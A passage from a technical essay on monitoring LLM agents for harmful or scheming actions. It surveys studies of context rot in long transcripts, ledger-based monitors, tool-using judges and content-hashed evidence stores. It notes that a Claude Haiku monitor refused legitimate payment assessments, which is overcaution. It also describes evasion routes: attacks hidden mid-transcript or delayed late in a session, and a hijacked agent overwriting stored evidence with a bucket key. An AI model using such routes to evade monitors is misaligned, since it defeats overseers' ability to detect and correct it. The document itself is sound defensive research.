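Anthropic withholds the agent's prose because it might persuade the classifier, but the prose can also reveal what the agent is hiding. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors that read only an agent's actions with monitors that also read its reasoning. Access to the reasoning improved detection when the agent wrote openly about a hidden side task but its tool calls showed no sign of it.

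The paper's main tests still give the monitor only the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what it is doing. An operator could run two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without. Anthropic describes the two approaches as complementary.

For code, the missing context is often the rest of the project. Many automatic reviewers receive only the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds or removes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT-5 reviewer given only the diff caught many important problems but raised frequent false alarms. When it could also read the whole repository and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

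This is one of the few direct comparisons between a reviewer that can fetch context and one that can't, but it doesn't separate the value of reading other files from that of running the code. A side store could supply the files to a monitor behind a one-way link, but the monitor would also need a working copy of the project on its own side to run the code.

### Retrieved documents

Withholding retrieved documents may do less harm than withholding any other kind of context, at least when the documents have no bearing on the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as a search system might. The passages did not change the right verdict. Five guard models judged every request with and without them.

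The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and from 3% to 24% depending on the model. About 72% of the changes went from right to wrong. Because every request was harmful, each of those was a new miss, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. When the guard models judged replies instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found 64% were for the worse.

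The study measures the effect of adding irrelevant documents, but not of leaving out a relevant one. In the injected history, the web page contains the instruction that caused the upload. Whether the monitor needs that page depends on what else it has received. If it has all the user's messages, it can detect that nobody asked for the upload and flag it without identifying what prompted it. Staff would still want the page afterwards, to find out whether the agent was hijacked or acted on its own.

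A page becomes decisive if the user's permission refers to it, as when the user tells the agent to use the address on the contractor's contact page. If the monitor has the message but not the page, TV is 0 again.

### Classifiers that read only new input

A system can withhold context to save time as well as to resist manipulation. For speed, some of OpenAI's safety classifiers stopped rereading the full history, but Yu and Nathan give no detection rates from before or after the change.

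A classifier that processes only new input could still judge it in context, by keeping its own running notes or by consulting the history in the server's memory when something looked odd. The change might then not make it less accurate. If the classifier does start afresh with each input, the closest measurement is the jailbreak test, where reading each message alone more than doubled the false alarms. How far that result would carry over depends on what the classifier looks for. A request for something plainly forbidden may fit in one message, but a classifier checking whether a file upload was allowed may need to see permission given hundreds of calls earlier.

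A monitor that must act in time also has to judge without seeing later items. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) measures this effect with monitors that look for errors in a model's reasoning. The monitors missed 42.2% of the faulty cases when they judged the reasoning step by step, compared with 38.3% when they judged it as a whole. Balanced accuracy was 61.4% step by step and 63.7% as a whole. The paper treats the gap as a sign that live monitoring is harder, but cautions against reading it as an exact measure of how much harder.

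The monitors varied widely around this average. A chain of reasoning fails if any step is flagged, so longer chains are more prone to false alarms. Judging step by step, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 96.7% of the sound cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 17.8%. DeepSeek's monitor would therefore have interrupted correct work more than four times out of five.

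## Why monitors miss more in longer records

By call 180, the customer-file session holds about 370,000 tokens. If the agent's side has sent them all, the monitor can open any item in the record. Reading the record in one pass means putting all of it into a single prompt and asking the model for a verdict. A model can overlook an item in its prompt, and it does so more often as the prompt gets longer. Researchers call this context rot.

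### An attack after 800,000 harmless tokens

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) measured how longer transcripts affect monitors. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000. *Back to Basics* cites their result as one reason to think that earlier tests overestimated how well monitors perform.

They built long transcripts in two ways. For obvious attacks, they took a harmless transcript of real work with Claude Code and added a malicious command to one of the agent's shell commands, which either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. For subtler attacks, they took transcripts from a benchmark called MonitorBench, in which an AI maliciously disables a firewall, and added harmless Claude Code transcripts before them or at both ends.

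The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at several levels of reasoning effort. Each read a whole transcript and answered true or false on whether it contained harmful actions. With 800,000 harmless tokens added in front, the monitors missed the firewall attacks 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

The padding took no evidence away, so the ceiling on balanced accuracy stayed the same and the monitors fell further below it.

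Attacks were hardest to notice in the middle of a transcript, especially for a model that answered without reasoning first. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, that model's detection rate fell to 5%. The rate for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. In the customer-file session, the web page with the planted instruction could easily be in the middle.

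Comparisons between transcript lengths are more reliable than comparisons between models. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure that rate precisely, so one model may have caught more attacks just because it flagged more transcripts overall. Each attack occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and attacks spread over a whole session could be even harder to detect. Even with a short attack, an agent that would be caught early in a session might avoid detection by waiting until later.

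### Reasoning, repeated checks, reminders and training

More reasoning usually helped the monitors notice attacks. But Opus 4.6 did not use the larger reasoning budget, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from the extra budget when the padding came before the firewall attack.

Checking the session repeatedly as it grew also helped. Each check covers everything up to that point, so if a check runs soon after an attack, the attack is near the end of the prompt instead of in the middle. But the prompt still includes everything before the attack, and in the 800,000-token test, a long beginning was enough to cause misses. In the worked example, checking after every tenth call would take 20 readings and a total of 4.4 million tokens, more than ten times the tokens needed to read the finished session once.

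More checks also bring more false alarms, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found for step-by-step monitoring. If each of 20 checks had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless session, about a third of harmless sessions would be flagged at least once. The real share would be lower because the checks overlap and tend to make the same mistakes, but the operator might still need to set a higher threshold for flagging at each check.

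Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped with the obvious attacks, but not with firewall attacks that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side.

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, gave mixed results. After training on transcripts with one-line attacks, GPT-4.1 became much better at finding similar attacks, but its gain on the padded firewall transcripts was not statistically significant. Training on artificial office logs, such as a list of company purchases with rules about who needed approval, helped slightly with the one-line attacks but made the model worse on the firewall transcripts. All the training inputs were 65,000 tokens long, so training on longer ones might help more.

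### How far the problem extends

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported a similar decline in tasks other than monitoring. The 18 models it tested became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks such as finding one sentence in a long text. Their accuracy fell faster when the question was less similar to the sentence that answered it. Sentences that only resembled the answer also reduced accuracy more in longer inputs. A monitor is likely to face both difficulties, because a general question about harmful behaviour doesn't resemble an upload command, and a coding session is full of harmless commands that look much like a harmful one.

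Unlike Martin and Roger, Chroma found no notable effect of position. This may be because Chroma's question named the fact the model had to find, whereas a monitor has to notice something nobody has described to it. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in showing that long prompts work badly. But *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) also describes context rot, which led open models to give uncertain answers too early during long searches.

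Averages can hide large differences between models. When Xu lengthened sessions from 2 turns to 64, two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that their short-session scores did not predict.

The monitors in these tests are older than the best current models. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index, according to *Kelly Hong*, an Epoch page listing that researcher's reports. Either model might miss far fewer attacks than Opus 4.6 did. Xu's result suggests that operators should test this on sessions as long as those their own agents produce.

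### Extracting facts before judging

Long records can also make a monitor suspicious of harmless sessions. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. The monitor gives each session a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The suspicion gap is the mean score of the malicious sessions minus the mean score of the harmless ones. The gap is near zero when the monitor scores both groups about the same on average, and negative when it scores the harmless sessions higher.

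The researchers built four kinds of violation into the sessions:

- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the authorised one.
- It pays the wrong person for a role, although a file names the right one.
- It splits a prohibited $9,500 transfer into three payments of $3,100.
- It takes money from the dining budget when the user has allowed only the resort budget.

Researchers padded the sessions with harmless email and file searches, with the longest exceeding 50,000 tokens. They also made a benign version of each malicious session by removing or reversing the violation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read everything in one pass, the gap between its suspicion of the malicious sessions and of their benign versions fell to about zero in the longest sessions.

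Yang and colleagues propose an alternative in which one model reads the whole session and writes a ledger, a neutral list of the relevant facts. A second model receives only the ledger and the safety rules, and gives the score. This kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation in the longest sessions. For the customer file, a ledger could put the user's request from turn 3 next to the upload from call 180, even though they might be about 177 calls apart in the record.

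The comparison somewhat favours the ledger, because Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation. Each prompt specified what sort of fact the first model should collect, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. A real operator would not know which violation to prepare for. The suspicion gap is also a difference between averages, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

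Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess split payments in every session of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help launder money. Asking it in neutral terms to extract entries from a log avoided these refusals, but the resulting list sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second model gave them a low score. The weakest model tested, Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex violations even with a ledger.

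*Back to Basics* tests a related design where an extractor reads the session and picks out at least ten steps, and an evaluator judges only those. Software also attached hints to suspicious steps. With the hints, this design separated harmful from harmless sessions better than a single pass over the agent's tool calls did, for all six models tested. The single-pass monitor used a standard prompt and didn't receive tool outputs, so splitting the work may not explain the whole difference.

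Using a stronger model only as the evaluator brought 84% of the benefit of using it for both stages in one comparison and 91% in another. Using it only as the extractor brought 21% of the benefit in the first comparison and none of it in the second. An operator could therefore use a cheap model to read the session and an expensive one to evaluate the short list of extracts. Neither design reduces the amount of reading, because the first model still reads the whole session.

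### Taking notes and reading in parts

A monitor can take notes as a session proceeds instead of reading the whole record at once. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such monitor, MAGE, which updates a fixed-size memory after each step. On the LongSafety benchmark, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55% as the conversations grew longer. Hong and colleagues suggest that the memory loses weak early clues because MAGE updates it before their importance is clear.

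TRACE, the paper's own method, fell only from 79% to 76%. It waits until the session ends, then condenses it into 16 numerical vectors, which it has learned to fill with evidence of risk. A second model then judges the full transcript, using these vectors as a guide, so TRACE doesn't reduce the amount of reading either. The tests used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Reading in parts is another option, and it also works when the whole record doesn't fit in the model's prompt. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) hides a sentence containing a seven-digit number in novels of up to 512,000 tokens. With ordinary reading, a small open model missed every sentence beyond the part of the novel it could hold. The paper's method found nearly all of them in texts up to four times as long as the model could hold. When the whole text fit, the paper's method answered two to three times faster,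 but ordinary reading was slightly more accurate.

When a long record is split into parts and each reader passes a summary to the next, the size of the parts matters. *Traj-CoA* (2025) uses such a chain to predict lung cancer risk from medical records. With the total fixed at 80,000 tokens, parts of 8,000 tokens gave better predictions than parts of 2,000 or 16,000. According to the paper, small parts require many rounds of summarising, which can lose early details, while large parts bring back the problem of overlooking things in the middle. The best size for an agent's session could well be different.

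### Searching the record with tools

A judge with tools can open selected parts of a stored record instead of receiving all of it in a prompt. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on recordings of people using computers. The recordings had a median length of 121 steps, and the judge had to decide whether each one fulfilled its instruction. Annotators carried out pairs of closely related tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions to create failures that looked like successes.

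The table gives balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest cases for the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested both ways. The last column gives the average number of input tokens per recording for the judge with tools, across the whole benchmark.

| Model | Whole recording in one prompt | Searching with tools | Input tokens with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 514,000 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 244,000 |
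| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 324,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 1,393,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 1,041,000 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 191,000 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 243,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 102,000 |

Four models did better with tools and four did worse, and GPT-5.5 gained the most. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares published scores and also finds uneven gains.

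The program that runs the judge also affects its score. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in Codex and 51.2% in another program, OpenHands. The single-prompt judges also received shrunken screenshots, so comparing them with the judges that could search doesn't isolate the effect of searching. It also doesn't test safety directly, because the judges were looking for failed tasks, most of which would do no harm.

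Searching cost $0.40 per recording with GPT-5.5, $0.62 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.66 with Claude Opus 4.7. Lù and colleagues give no costs for the single-prompt judges. GPT-5.5 made an average of 18.6 tool calls per recording. If each call resent the judge's own history, that repeated text probably made up much of its 514,000 tokens.

Selection can save more tokens when a signal that takes little compute shows where to look. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) presents a method that checks only the points where several agents' reasoning diverges. The method uses 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for a judge that reads everything.

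A small classifier can also make the first selection. *Signals and Queries* (2026) uses one to decide which of 36 policies are relevant to a conversation. Asking a language model about each policy takes about 69,000 prompt tokens per turn, while the classifier needs none. When both find the same share of relevant policies, the classifier lets through more irrelevant ones, but a language model can then remove those from the much shorter list. Neither system monitors agents for harm, but a monitor could divide the work the same way.

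### What these results count against

All of these tests concern what a model reads and how, so context rot is a reason to avoid putting everything the monitor receives into one prompt. It gives the operator no reason to prefer a session that the sender has trimmed. The monitor's side can store the whole customer-file session and put only the upload command, the user's messages and a few search results in the prompt, which can then be as short as one built from a trimmed session.

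With the full record available, the monitor's maximum possible accuracy also stays high, and a short prompt helps it get closer to that maximum. If the first selection lacks something, the monitor can open another item, or a second monitor can select differently from the same record. If staff later get a better model, they can run it on old sessions. None of these options can recover an item the sender has dropped, unless the monitor can reach a copy.

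This argument assumes that the monitor can select what it reads. If a monitor always reads everything it receives in one pass, sending it more items can make its verdicts worse. The operator might do better to send a shorter record until someone builds a selection step, though the omitted items would then also be unavailable for later investigations.

### When the monitor selects the wrong items

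Part of the argument for sending everything was that the sender can't predict which item will matter. A monitor that reads selectively has to make that prediction too, and an item it never opens can't inform its verdict any more than one it never received. Selective reading might therefore just move the problem from the sender to the monitor.

*Back to Basics* measured how often this kind of mistake happens, using 974 harmful sessions for which the researchers knew at which step the attack took place. The table gives the share of those sessions in which the extractor passed that step to the evaluator.

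| Extractor | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.6% | 90.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 93.6% | 96.9% |

Without hints, the two weakest extractors left out the attack in about a third of the sessions, even though they read each session in full. The sessions were short, since the two stages together read only 33,000 to 41,000 tokens on average. An extractor that reads 800,000 tokens in one pass is also exposed to context rot, so it might leave out attacks more often.

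The hints came mostly from ordinary software. One program linked steps that touched the same file, another scanned for passwords and known dangerous patterns, and a third compared each action with a small language model's list of what the task allowed. The hints identified about 90% of the attack steps and increased the number of input tokens by 16% to 19%. But an attacker who knows the rules may be able to avoid them, and detection could then fall to the level without hints, according to the paper.

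For the better models, the extractor had passed the attack step to the evaluator in most of the attacks that the monitor missed. With hints, Qwen3.6-Flash passed on the attack step 96.9% of the time, but the complete monitor caught only 51.8% of harmful sessions at a 5% false-alarm rate. The extractor may still have left out other steps that would have shown what the attack step meant.

Selecting from a stored record is also easier once the monitor has a particular action to investigate. A monitor that suspects the upload can search for the destination address. The extractors had no such starting point for finding the attack, and neither does a sender choosing items in advance.

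The objection is harder to answer when no action looks doubtful. In one *AgentHorizon* case, the agent ended its workflow by sending an unrequested message to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 could search the whole recording but judged the task successful, while GPT-5.5 rejected the recording. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording. It rejected and correctly named the problem in 24.1% of the recordings with harmful side effects. No other judge with tools exceeded 12.1%. These figures understate detection because they exclude rejections in which the judge named the wrong kind of mistake.

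An attack can also consist of steps that each look routine. Suppose the agent copies customer records into a log file at call 60, and at call 180 uploads the log, as it does at the end of every session. Because the upload looks routine, the monitor may not look up what the log contains. Software that links steps through the files they share could connect the two calls, but only if the record of call 60 has reached the monitor's side.

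## Storing context once and fetching it by its hash

A monitor can connect the upload at call 180 with the copying at call 60 only if it has both items on its own side and a way to find the earlier one. The agent's side can provide this by sending each item once and then referring to it by its content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the item's bytes. Engineers call this content addressing, because the hash serves as the item's address in storage.

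### Pushing an item and looking it up

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any sequence of bytes into a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Some inputs must share a hash, since there are more possible inputs than hashes, but nobody has yet found two that do.

With a side store, the method works like this:

1. When an item enters the conversation, the host converts it to bytes in a fixed format and computes the hash.
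2. The host checks its list of the hashes it has already pushed. If this one is new, it pushes the item's bytes and adds the hash to the list.
3. After each call, the host pushes a call record, which contains the session, the call number, the time and the hashes of the items, but none of their text.
4. A receiving program on the monitor's side computes the hash of the bytes that arrived and saves them in the side store under that hash.
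5. To read an item, the monitor takes its hash from a call record and looks it up in the store. It then recomputes the hash to check that the bytes haven't changed.

The host and the monitor independently compute the same address for each item, so the host needs no reply and the method works over a one-way link. In many other storage systems, the store chooses the address and sends it back to the writer. Serial numbers chosen by the host would also work without a reply, but they wouldn't help the host recognise a repeated item or the monitor detect an altered one.

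At call 180 in the customer-file case, the monitor can fetch just the user's message from turn 3. It sends the query only to the side store, so neither the agent nor the host gets a signal that the monitor is checking the upload.

This works only if the host has already pushed the message. The hashes of 200 items take 6.4 KB, and nobody can reconstruct 1.6 MB of text from them. If the text never arrived, the hash can only confirm a copy that the monitor gets elsewhere, which is sometimes useful. For example, an operator could install the agent's standard instructions and tool descriptions on the monitor's side along with the software, so the host would need to send only their hashes.

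### Lists of hashes also grow with the square

Suppose each call in the 200-call session adds one item of 8,000 bytes. Together with the 40,000-byte fixed prompt, the distinct content comes to 1.64 MB. The simplest call record lists the hash of every item added so far, so the first record has one hash and the last has 200. Altogether the records contain

1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 hashes,

which take up about 640 KB. That is tiny compared with the 167 MB of resent prompts, but it still grows with the square of the session's length. After about 500 calls, the lists take up more space than the content they refer to.

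A record can instead contain the new item's hash and the previous record's hash, which serves as a pointer to that record. Each record then needs 64 bytes for hashes, and the whole session needs about 13 KB.

| Calls | Distinct content | Records that list every hash so far | Records with a pointer and one new hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 MB | 0.04 MB | 3 KB |
| 200 | 1.64 MB | 0.64 MB | 13 KB |
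| 400 | 3.24 MB | 2.57 MB | 26 KB |
| 2,000 | 16.0 MB | 64.0 MB | 128 KB |

For the company with 10,000 sessions a day, full lists would add 6.4 GB to the 16.4 GB of content, while pointers would add 0.13 GB. These figures are for hashes stored as raw bytes. In text formats such as JSON, hashes usually take twice the space because each byte is written as two characters.

To rebuild the prompt at call 180, the monitor has to follow 179 pointers, which takes a local database very little time. But if one record is lost, the monitor can't reach the records before it. Putting a full list of hashes in every 50th record would fix most of this problem and would add 16 KB. If record 60 went missing, the list in record 100 would still contain the hash of the item from call 60.

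Pointers also help with compaction, forks and sub-agents. The first record after a compaction can point to the record before it, so the monitor can still fetch the user's own words in turn 3 after they have dropped out of the agent's prompt. When a user forks a conversation, both branches can point back to the same record, so the shared history is stored only once. A sub-agent's first record can point to the call that started it, so the monitor can connect the two agents' work.

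### Git and Merkle trees

Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, works in much the same way. It names each version of a file by a hash of its contents and a short header. A directory listing contains the hashes of its files, and a commit, which records a saved state of the project, contains the hashes of the top directory and the previous commit. Git therefore stores a file only once if it stays the same through a thousand commits.

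Each commit's hash also depends on all the commits before it, so altering an old file changes the hash of every later commit. Linked call records have the same property. If somebody rewrites turn 3 on the host, the altered history won't match the pointers the monitor received earlier.

When two copies of a Git project synchronise over a network, the programs first exchange messages to work out what the receiver lacks, which a one-way link doesn't allow. For machines that can't connect, Git's `bundle` command packs part of a project's history into a file. The user has to specify what the other machine already has. If the file includes too much, the other machine ignores the duplicates, but if it leaves out an earlier commit that the new ones need, the other machine can't use it. A host behind a one-way link can't check what the receiver has either, so it should push an item again when it's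 unsure whether the receiver has it.

To build a Merkle tree, software hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. With 200 items the tree has eight levels of pairs, so the monitor can get from the last hash to any item in eight lookups instead of following up to 199 pointers. Adding an item changes at most one pair on each level. If the host pushed every changed pair after every call, they would total less than 90 KB over the session, more than the pointers but much less than the full lists.

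### OpenTelemetry's upload hook

The closest thing in use today is OpenTelemetry's upload hook, which implements the standard's option to store content separately. After each model call, the program that runs the agent passes the instructions, inputs and outputs to the hook, which writes them to files in a folder or cloud storage bucket. The telemetry carries references to those files. The Python package that contains the hook is in beta, and its October release still lists the hook's settings (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

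Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* explains how to set this up for agents built with two frameworks. In its example, one call produces three files, for the input, the output and the system instructions. Their names are identical except for their endings, so they are not content hashes, which would be different for files with different contents.

System instructions are now an exception. According to OpenTelemetry's notes for version 0.2b0 of the package, the hook names the file of system instructions by its SHA-256 hash and checks whether the file already exists before uploading it. The reason given in the pull request, *Use an sha 256 hash of the system instructions as it's upload filename*, is that system instructions are usually text and unlikely to change. Its description mentions MD5 instead of SHA-256, but MD5 would have been a worse choice because people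 can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. The notes list no similar change for inputs and outputs.

In the worked example, storing the system instructions once would save at most 8 MB of the 167 MB. The rest is conversation history, which the input files repeat for every call. Naming the input files by their hashes would not help, because each one contains the whole conversation so far and differs from the previous one by an item. External storage alone only moves the quadratic growth from the telemetry to the bucket. To avoid that growth, the hook would have to hash each message separately.

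Developers can supply their own hook, so an operator could build this. In OpenTelemetry's format, a tool's output includes the identifier of the call that requested it. If an agent reads the same file twice, the two messages differ even though the text is the same, so the hook should hash the text separately from the identifier. It should also write a message's fields in a fixed order before hashing, because the package's own function for converting messages to JSON doesn't sort them by default.

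The references are not yet standardised. In April 2026, the convention still had a to-do note in place of a common approach. Google's example stores the reference to the input in the field `gen_ai.input.messages_ref`, while OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation* uses `gen_ai.input.messages.ref`. A monitor that reads telemetry from several kinds of agent would have to recognise both names.

Even without hashing, a bucket can hold the large prompts that long sessions produce. Google Cloud's *Instrument generative AI applications* recommends buckets over log entries partly because Google's logging service discards entries larger than 256 KiB. In the worked example, the prompt alone passes that limit at call 29, so an operator who put full prompts in the log would lose the entry for call 180.

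### Who can write to the store

The hook runs inside the same program as the agent, so that program needs permission to write to the bucket. Google's guide tells administrators to give it the Storage Object User role. According to Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage*, this role lets a program create, read, change and delete files.

An agent that can run commands might be able to use the same permission. The example in aabmass (2025), the pull request that introduced the uploader, puts the bucket's access key in the program's environment variables, which commands started by the program normally inherit. A hijacked agent could use the key to replace the stored copy of the web page with a harmless one. The reference in the telemetry would still work, and because the file's name isn't a hash, the monitor couldn't tell that the file had changed. The agent might also be able to read the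 conversations of other agents that use the bucket.

Google offers a narrower role, Storage Object Creator, which allows a program to add files but not to view, overwrite or delete them. An agent with this role could still add false files, but it couldn't change the ones already there. However, the hook could no longer check whether a file exists, so it would have to keep a record of what it had uploaded, or try uploading the file again and let the store reject the duplicate.

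OpenTelemetry also allows uploading from a collector, a separate program that receives the telemetry. If the collector runs on another machine, the agent's program doesn't need a storage key. But the full content then has to pass through the telemetry system, so OpenTelemetry advises operators to adjust the system's batching to handle the volume.

Behind a one-way link, the receiving program can be the only one with permission to add items. It should compute every hash itself instead of accepting the sender's. Otherwise, one compromised host could store a harmless page under a malicious page's hash before another host pushes the malicious page. The receiving program should also never overwrite an item. The monitor needs only read permission. With only that permission, it can't alter the evidence even if some text deceives it.

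A hash doesn't guarantee that the stored text is what the model received. Under the convention, a hook should be able to modify messages before storing them. An operator can use the hook to remove passwords, but whoever controls it can also remove evidence. In both cases, the hash is computed from the edited version.

### References to content that never arrived

A call record can arrive without the content it refers to. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util* documents a queue that holds 20 uploads by default and drops new ones when it is full. If the hook fails with an error, the package logs the error and lets the agent continue. This is sensible for software whose main job is to run an agent, but the monitor may then be unable to fetch the content.

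If an item is missing, the monitor can at least identify it by the hash in the record that refers to it, which it couldn't do if no record mentioned the item. The host should push each item before the record that refers to it. If the record still arrives first, the monitor should wait briefly for the item before treating it as missing.

Over a one-way link, the best protection against loss is to send each item more than once. If the link loses 1% of items at random, sending each of 200 items once leaves an 87% chance that at least one is missing. Sending each item twice reduces this to 2%, and three times to 0.02%. Three copies of everything take up 4.9 MB, about 3% of the size of the resent prompts. The host should spread the copies over several minutes or hours, since one outage could otherwise block all of them.

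A newer version of the hook tests at startup whether uploading works, according to OpenTelemetry's notes for version 0.4b0. This test needs a response from the store, so it can't confirm delivery across a diode.

### Items the sender wrongly skips

The host's list of pushed hashes records what it sent, which may differ from what arrived. If an item gets lost, its hash is still on the list, so the host never pushes it again. Resending the prompt each time avoids this problem, because the next prompt repairs the loss.

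The damage is worse when the lost item is shared across sessions. If all 10,000 daily sessions use the same fixed prompt and its only copy is lost, the monitor lacks the agent's instructions in every one of them. To prevent this, the host could start a new list for each session. It would then push the fixed prompt 10,000 times a day, which adds about 0.4 GB to 16 GB of other content. That increase is small overall, but the share is larger in short sessions. In a 10-call session, the fixed prompt makes up a third of the distinct content.

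With a two-way connection, a sender can find out that the receiver no longer has an item. ostruct's *Upload Cache Guide* describes a tool that remembers which files it has uploaded to OpenAI. If somebody deletes a file there by hand, the tool gets a "not found" reply and removes the file from its cache. It also cleans up by age, after 14 days by default. A host behind a one-way link can't get that reply, but it can also expire its entries by age and push the items again.

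The monitor's store can also lose items after they arrive, for example if staff restore it from an old backup. Staff then have to ask whoever runs the host to clear its list. The agent should have no access to that list, because an attacker who could add the web page's hash to it would prevent the host from ever pushing the page, without changing the page or the call record.

### Web pages that change

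The monitor needs a stored copy of the page, not just its web address. The owner of the page in the injected history could remove the planted instruction an hour later, or show it only to visitors that look like AI agents. A monitor that opened the address would then find nothing wrong. It would also contact a server that the attacker may control, and the visit would reveal that somebody was checking.

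The host should therefore hash and push the bytes that the agent received. If the page's text changes between two retrievals, the store will hold both versions, and the monitor can see which one came before the upload. Pages that show the time or rotating adverts will produce a new item on every visit, which wastes some space but keeps the evidence accurate.

Images and documents need extra care because OpenTelemetry's format allows a message to contain only a link to them. The message's hash then covers the link but not the file it points to. Sometimes the model's provider downloads the file, and the host never has a copy. The host could download it separately, but a hostile server could send it a different file. It is safer for the host to download the file first, save a copy in the side store, and send the same bytes to the model.

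### Small edits and content-defined chunking

Coding agents often read a file, change a line and read the file again. Each version has a different hash, so it counts as a new item. If an agent reads a 100 KB file 20 times with a small edit between readings, the host pushes 2 MB of nearly identical text.

Cutting each version into blocks of equal size and hashing the blocks doesn't solve this. A line inserted near the top shifts everything after it, so nearly every block changes. Content-defined chunking avoids the problem by letting the text determine where each block, or chunk, ends:

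1. A program moves a window of, say, 48 bytes along the text, one byte at a time.
2. At each position, it computes a quick hash of the bytes in the window.
3. It ends the chunk wherever the last 12 bits of that hash are all zero. This happens about once in 4,096 positions, so chunks average about 4 KB.

Whether a chunk ends at a given place depends only on the 48 bytes before it, so an inserted line changes the chunk it falls in and sometimes the next one. Later chunks keep their old contents and hashes. An edit tends to fall in a longer chunk than average, so each new version of the file adds about 8 KB of text and a list of about 25 hashes. The 20 readings take up about 270 KB instead of 2 MB. Backup programs such as Borg and restic use this method to store successive versions of files.

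Chunking does little for small items. An 8 KB tool output contains only two or three chunks, so an edit usually changes a large part of it. The single lines that *TraceLite* found in several tool outputs are also too short for 4 KB chunks to match, and ordinary compression handles them better. If a tool prints line numbers beside a file's text, inserting one line renumbers everything below it and changes nearly all the later chunks. An operator could reasonably use chunking only for items above about 50 KB and hash the rest whole. Each chunk can also get lost in transit, which leaves a gap in the item.

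### Guessing a short secret from its hash

A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the hashes match. This works whenever the list of plausible contents is short. If a user's whole message was "yes", anyone who sees its hash can work out the message immediately.

Longer secrets can be just as exposed. Suppose a tool output consists of a 16-digit bank card number. If an attacker knows the first six digits, which identify the bank, and computes the last, a check digit, a billion possibilities are left. A good graphics card can hash them all in about a second. Text around the number helps only if the attacker can't predict it, and software often uses the same wording every time.

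This matters most when more people can see the hashes than the content, as when engineers can read the telemetry but not the stored conversations. Content hashes in the telemetry would let those engineers work out the content of short items, which random file names would not reveal. ostruct avoids the problem by computing its hashes on the user's machine and not sending them to OpenAI.

The usual remedy is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the computation so that nobody can test guesses without the key. The host and the monitor's side both need the key, but they can't negotiate one over a one-way link. Instead, the host can choose a new key at the start of each session and send it to the side store, which the engineers who read the telemetry can't access. An item keeps the same hash throughout a session but gets a different one in the next, so the store keeps one copy per session.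 For the fixed prompt, this takes the 0.4 GB a day already mentioned.

### Deleting items that several sessions share

If two sessions contain the same item, deleting one session must not remove the item from the other. Git handles this by keeping every object that some branch still leads to, and deleting the others after a waiting period. A side store can do the same by checking which call records still refer to an item. Deleting every item 30 days after it arrived would be simpler, but it could remove an old item that a session from yesterday also contains.

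The host's list of pushed hashes makes deletion harder. Suppose the store deletes an item on day 30 because no remaining record refers to it. On day 31 a new session uses the same item, but the host doesn't push it because the hash is still on its list. The link is one-way, so the store can't send the host a notice that the item is gone. Entries on the host's list therefore have to expire before the store can delete the items. If entries expire after 14 days and the store keeps every item for at least 30 days after its last use, each entry will expire in time, and the host will push the item again the next time it is used.

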